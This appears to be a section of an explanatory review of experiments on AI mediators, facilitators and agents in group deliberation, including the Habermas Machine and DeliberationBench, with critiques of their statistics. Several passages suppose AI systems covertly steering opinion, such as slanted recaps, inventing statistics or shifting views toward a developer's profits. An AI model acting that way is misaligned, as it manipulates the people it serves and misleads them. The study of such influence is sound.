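The Habermas Machine drafts a statement that a whole group might endorse. Members write to it privately and don't talk to one another, unlike in the charity study, where facilitators posted messages during the group's conversation. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

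### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions.
3. A smaller model used each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
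4. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and picked a winner. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the members then ranked themselves.
5. Members privately criticised the statement that came top.
6. The system drafted revised statements in response to the critiques, and the members ranked those too.

Finally, members chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one, and preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, they preferred revised statements to those from a version of the system that had not seen their critiques, so they weren't just favouring whatever they read last.

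Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators by having one member of each of 75 groups mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

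Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions, or on whether the statements included the minority view. The paper's opening summary nonetheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

### Less division, but movement towards the majority

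Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after people used the Habermas Machine. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions.

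In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change. The machine's statements therefore seem to have had an effect that reading other people's opinions did not. But neither these groups nor the mediated ones held a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the machine reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would.

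The researchers also checked how much weight the statements gave to minorities. They used software to place each opinion and each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the statement towards their side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29, matching their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The machine did better than the summaries of large consultations that left out unusual opinions, perhaps because a group of five is small enough to include everyone's views and dissenters could object to the first draft.

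Members' own opinions moved the other way, more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can give a minority more than its share of the text and still leave the group closer to the majority's view. Auditors therefore need to check what people decide as well as what the mediator writes.

### Did bias in the AI move people's opinions?

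Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
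| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

People may have moved the same way because they found the same arguments convincing. But every group used the same mediator, so a biased mediator would also produce this pattern. A simple left-wing bias would not explain all five shifts, because national pride is usually a conservative cause. The model could still have different biases on different questions.

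To test for bias, the researchers calculated what fraction of the statements shown to each group fell on the "agree" side of that group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups that saw a larger share of these statements also moved further towards agreeing. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.15), and they concluded that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

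The test is evidence against a strong link between the side a group's statements favoured and the way the group moved. However, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If the slope relates one proportion to another, as the description suggests, a slope of 0.25 would mean that a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" had about 12 percentage points more of its members move that way than a group whose statements leaned each way equally often. The shift on asylum was about that size.

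Like the test of discussion leaders in São Tomé, this one relies on differences between groups, so it would miss a bias that affected every group equally. Some kinds of bias might not affect the scores, because a statement can sit exactly at the group's median and still give one side the more persuasive reasons. The software's placement of people's opinions also has a correlation of only 0.64 with what they think, and noise in a measure like this tends to pull the estimated slope towards zero.

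A better test would have randomly assigned some of the assembly's groups to discuss the same nine questions without the AI mediator. If those groups had also moved from 60% to 75% on prisons, bias in the AI would be an unlikely explanation for the shift. The groups that read one another's opinions can't serve as this control, because the published comparison covers how much they agreed, not which way their views moved.

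### Who chooses the voting rule?

*Toward building deliberative digital media* raises a different concern, that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine may be "leading the witness" simply by showing people an AI-written consensus statement, which suggests an answer before they have worked one out. The concern also applies to the Habermas Machine, although participants write their own opinions first and can criticise the draft.

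Some of the system's developers returned to fairness in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which they first presented in April 2025. They accept that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it writes, and argue that developers should build fairness into each part of the system and keep checking it.

One of those parts is the rule that turns predicted rankings into a winner. Suppose three members slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two would accept B but strongly object to A. A wins a majority vote three to two. A rule that picks the statement most acceptable to the least satisfied member would choose B. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice rule that would select A here, while an experiment with its predecessor tested rules that give more weight to the most dissatisfied member. Neither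 kind of rule is neutral, but people can read and debate either one much more easily than a prompt instructing a model to "recap views".

The predictions are harder to inspect. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. The simulated election would then misrepresent what those people want. The test for bias in the citizens' assembly would probably miss this, because it measured the average direction of each group, not whose preferences the system got wrong. The developers could check by comparing predicted rankings with members' actual rankings, separately for different kinds of people.

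### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

An AI can also influence a discussion that it never joins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants talk privately with a chatbot for seven minutes before discussing a US policy in groups of three. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, ask people what they knew and assumed, and help them consider how an opponent might reason. Other participants answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video. The 1,173 participants, in 391 groups, discussed work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

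Discussions scored higher for quality after the chatbot than after the video (d = 0.31). Google's Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge of quality, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by comparing its scores with another model's and having people check a sample of 108 messages.

The distance between a group's two most extreme members on a seven-point scale narrowed during the discussion in all three conditions.

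| Before the discussion | Distance between extremes narrowed by | Average change in a person's opinion over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues say that opinions converged most among people who had used the chatbot, but they test each condition separately and don't report a test of the difference between conditions. The p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the chatbot groups' figure is about as uncertain, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.19 between the two.

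The chatbot did lead people to reconsider earlier. About 30% of those who used it changed their answer before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video groups caught up during the discussion, and by the end the total amount of change and its average direction were similar in all three conditions. Opinion moved by about a third of a point against both facial recognition and the Medicaid requirements, and barely moved on broadcasting.

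Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". The similar amount of change across conditions is weak support for this, because people in different conditions can change their minds equally often but in opposite directions. The similar direction of change is better support, but the estimate is imprecise. Each policy had about 130 people per condition. If their changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about 0.3 points either side of the estimate, even before accounting for group members' influence on one another. That is almost as large as the whole shift against facial recognition. The result makes a strong push in one direction unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

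### Adding missing views or seeking common ground

A facilitator's instructions can also determine which way it steers the group. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two facilitators in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised the conversation and looked for common ground. The other checked the conversation against the views of more than 12,000 respondents to a national survey, picked a type of person whose view was missing, and presented arguments from that perspective.

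The groups tended to become more moderate with the facilitator that added missing views. With the one that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. One of those two started with three of its four members opposed to the policy. The shift makes sense if the common ground in a one-sided group is mostly the majority's position.

But the experiment had only 16 students in four groups, with no group without a facilitator for comparison. Two of the four groups could easily have become more extreme by chance. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive, and the study is more useful as a source of a hypothesis for a larger experiment. That experiment should record each group's initial lean and test whether a facilitator that seeks common ground strengthens that lean.

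### When AI agents are members of the group

An AI agent participating as a member can influence a group without managing the discussion. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 find a shared way to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members wrote a description, then saw the description of a randomly chosen partner and how similar the two were. The researchers replaced some of the people with AI agents and measured how similar everyone's descriptions were in the last round.

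| AI agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. The final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 3 agents, but was mostly geometric in the group with 18, with words such as "triangle" and "square". The people in that group also agreed less with their group's final description. The similarity scores don't capture these differences, just as a consensus score doesn't distinguish between two different unanimous splits of a budget.

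Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions in groups with eight agents. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced similarity by almost 10% but increased their influence over the group's ideas relative to its words. Telling them to adopt their partners' wording reduced that relative influence without significantly changing similarity. How much a group agrees and who shaped the agreement can therefore change separately.

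These results probably rest on a single group for each condition, since the condition with three agents per group had three agents in total. Another 24 people might have settled on a different animal or agreed less, so the differences between groups may not be due to the number of agents. The published p-values don't account for this, because they treat members of the same group as independent. The contrast between rabbits and triangles is probably real because it is so large, but the drop in agreement with 8 or 12 agents needs replicating with many more groups.

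Agents also differ from facilitators in that they write their own descriptions, which other members then see and copy, whereas a facilitator is supposed to repeat what members have already said. The closest parallel in the charity study is GPT-5 mini's list of three ready-made splits.

### Does an unchanged average mean there was no steering?

If average opinion shifts no further in discussions with a model than in discussions without one, the model probably isn't pushing many groups in the same direction. This matters for a company or government that wants to use one model everywhere. But the model could still be steering groups in other ways, for instance by pushing different groups in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel out in the average.

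An AI can also change a single group's decision without changing the group's average opinion. Suppose three people rate a policy from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 means support.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mediator | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| With a mediator that encourages compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In a majority vote, the policy would pass without the mediator and fail with it. The same reversal could happen in every group without moving the average. If the chatbot in the reflection experiment did bring people closer together, it could have changed the result of a vote in this way. Li and colleagues did not ask the groups to vote, so we can't tell whether it would have.

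The rating scale may also be too crude to show how people's views changed. One participant in the reflection experiment argued against scanning faces live in public but in favour of searching footage with a warrant after a crime. If a chatbot led a group from wanting a warrant for every search to letting the police search whenever they like, the group's average rating of facial recognition might not change.

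A change in the average doesn't prove that an AI steered anyone, either. In the reflection experiment, opinion turned against facial recognition even among people who had watched a video instead of using the chatbot, so most of the shift probably came from the discussion. Without that comparison group, the shift would have seemed to come from the chatbot. The Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly has the same problem, because nobody knows how its members' views would have changed without the machine.

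### When is influence acceptable?

Researchers could measure steering perfectly and still not know whether it was wrong. People join discussions partly to have their minds changed, and a facilitator that never affected any decision would be of little use. The charity study has no correct answer against which to judge the shift, so researchers need some other standard.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey to see how opinions have changed. This is much more thorough than a five-minute chat. The deliberative poll in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* took about ten hours over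 two days in each of six countries.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, usually for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

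Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. This association was statistically significant for US political issues (p = 0.02) and for questions about how AI chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot was not enough to produce it. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

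People can accept this standard without agreeing on the right answer, which is its main attraction. A conservative and a socialist are unlikely to agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes, but both may accept that it is fair to change minds by having a random sample of citizens hear both sides and question competing experts. Participants in deliberative polls also tend to learn about the issues, which suggests that their new opinions are better informed.

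There are several good objections to judging models against polls, and Hewitt and colleagues raise some of them. The polls can be biased, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. Polls also go out of date, which is partly why the researchers left out immigration. And if a model gave people a relevant fact that the briefing had missed, it might have a better influence than the poll but would score worse.

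AI may have influenced the polls, too. In the poll on antimicrobial resistance, an AI-assisted platform controlled the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and moved the groups through the agenda. A benchmark built on polls like that would judge one automated facilitator against results that another may have influenced.

Two sets of changes can also be strongly correlated but differ greatly in size. Suppose a poll moved support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 points, and a chatbot moved it by 0.6, 1.5 and −0.3. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had three times as much influence. A model could also move opinion in the same direction as the polls on dozens of proposals, but in the opposite direction on the one that affects its developer's profits. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences one at a time, especially any that would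 benefit the developer.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark compares the opinions people end up with, not how they reached them. A chatbot that invented statistics would score well if its false claims moved people in the same direction as a poll's accurate briefing. Hewitt and colleagues accept that models may change minds in very different ways from deliberation and advise developers not to train models to do well on the benchmark.

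DeliberationBench also doesn't test groups. Each person talked to a model alone, so nobody else could notice a misleading claim, and there was no group to agree with. One sign that this matters is that opinions became less spread out in the original polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations with models, although the increase was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls, but not after the conversations. A facilitator in a group might make opinions more spread out, less spread out, or neither.

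Researchers could extend the idea to groups by having them discuss the same 65 proposals with and without a facilitator, then comparing the shift the facilitator added with the shift in the polls. For the charities, researchers would need a new poll in which a random sample of people spent a day learning about and discussing the three options. If these people also gave the women's charity less than the unfacilitated groups did, the facilitators' effect would be easier to defend.

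But people could still reasonably object to a facilitator that moved them towards a well-informed answer by misreporting what their colleagues had said. It should matter whether members can see the influence and respond to it. A facilitator that openly presents a missing argument may move a group further than one that posts slightly slanted recaps, but it is much easier to defend, because members can answer an argument they know the facilitator added and are less likely to question a recap they believe is neutral.

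### How the studies compare

The table covers the studies in this section, the charity study, and an experiment from *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, an assistant suggested ways to reword messages in divisive online conversations about politics, which people could accept, edit or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and nobody's policy positions changed noticeably.

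| Role of the AI | Study | What was at stake | Main outcome | Was steering tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facilitator | Parisi and colleagues | $7,200 for charities | Agreement on a budget | Yes, against groups without a facilitator, but only in an exploratory analysis |
| Writer of group statements | Tessler and colleagues | Opinions on UK policy | Endorsement of statements, division | Partly, by comparing the statements' slant with changes in opinion |
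| Message rewriter | Argyle and colleagues | Opinions on US politics | Quality of conversation | Only for individuals' policy positions |
| Partner for private reflection | Li and colleagues | Opinions on US policy | Quality of discussion | Yes, for average opinion but not for group decisions |
| Source of missing views or seeker of common ground | Xia and colleagues | Opinions on Dutch climate policy | Movement towards extremes | No, every group had a facilitator |
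| Group member | Chen and colleagues | Words for an abstract shape | Similarity of descriptions | Yes, but apparently with one group per condition |
| One-to-one discussion partner | Hewitt and colleagues | Opinions on US policy and AI | Match with deliberative polls | Yes, for individuals but not for groups |

Only the charity study's groups decided where real money went. Changing a survey answer has no consequences, so the other studies may overstate how much an AI could sway people who are affected by the result. They could also understate it, because people who must agree on one decision are under more pressure to accept whatever compromise the AI proposes.
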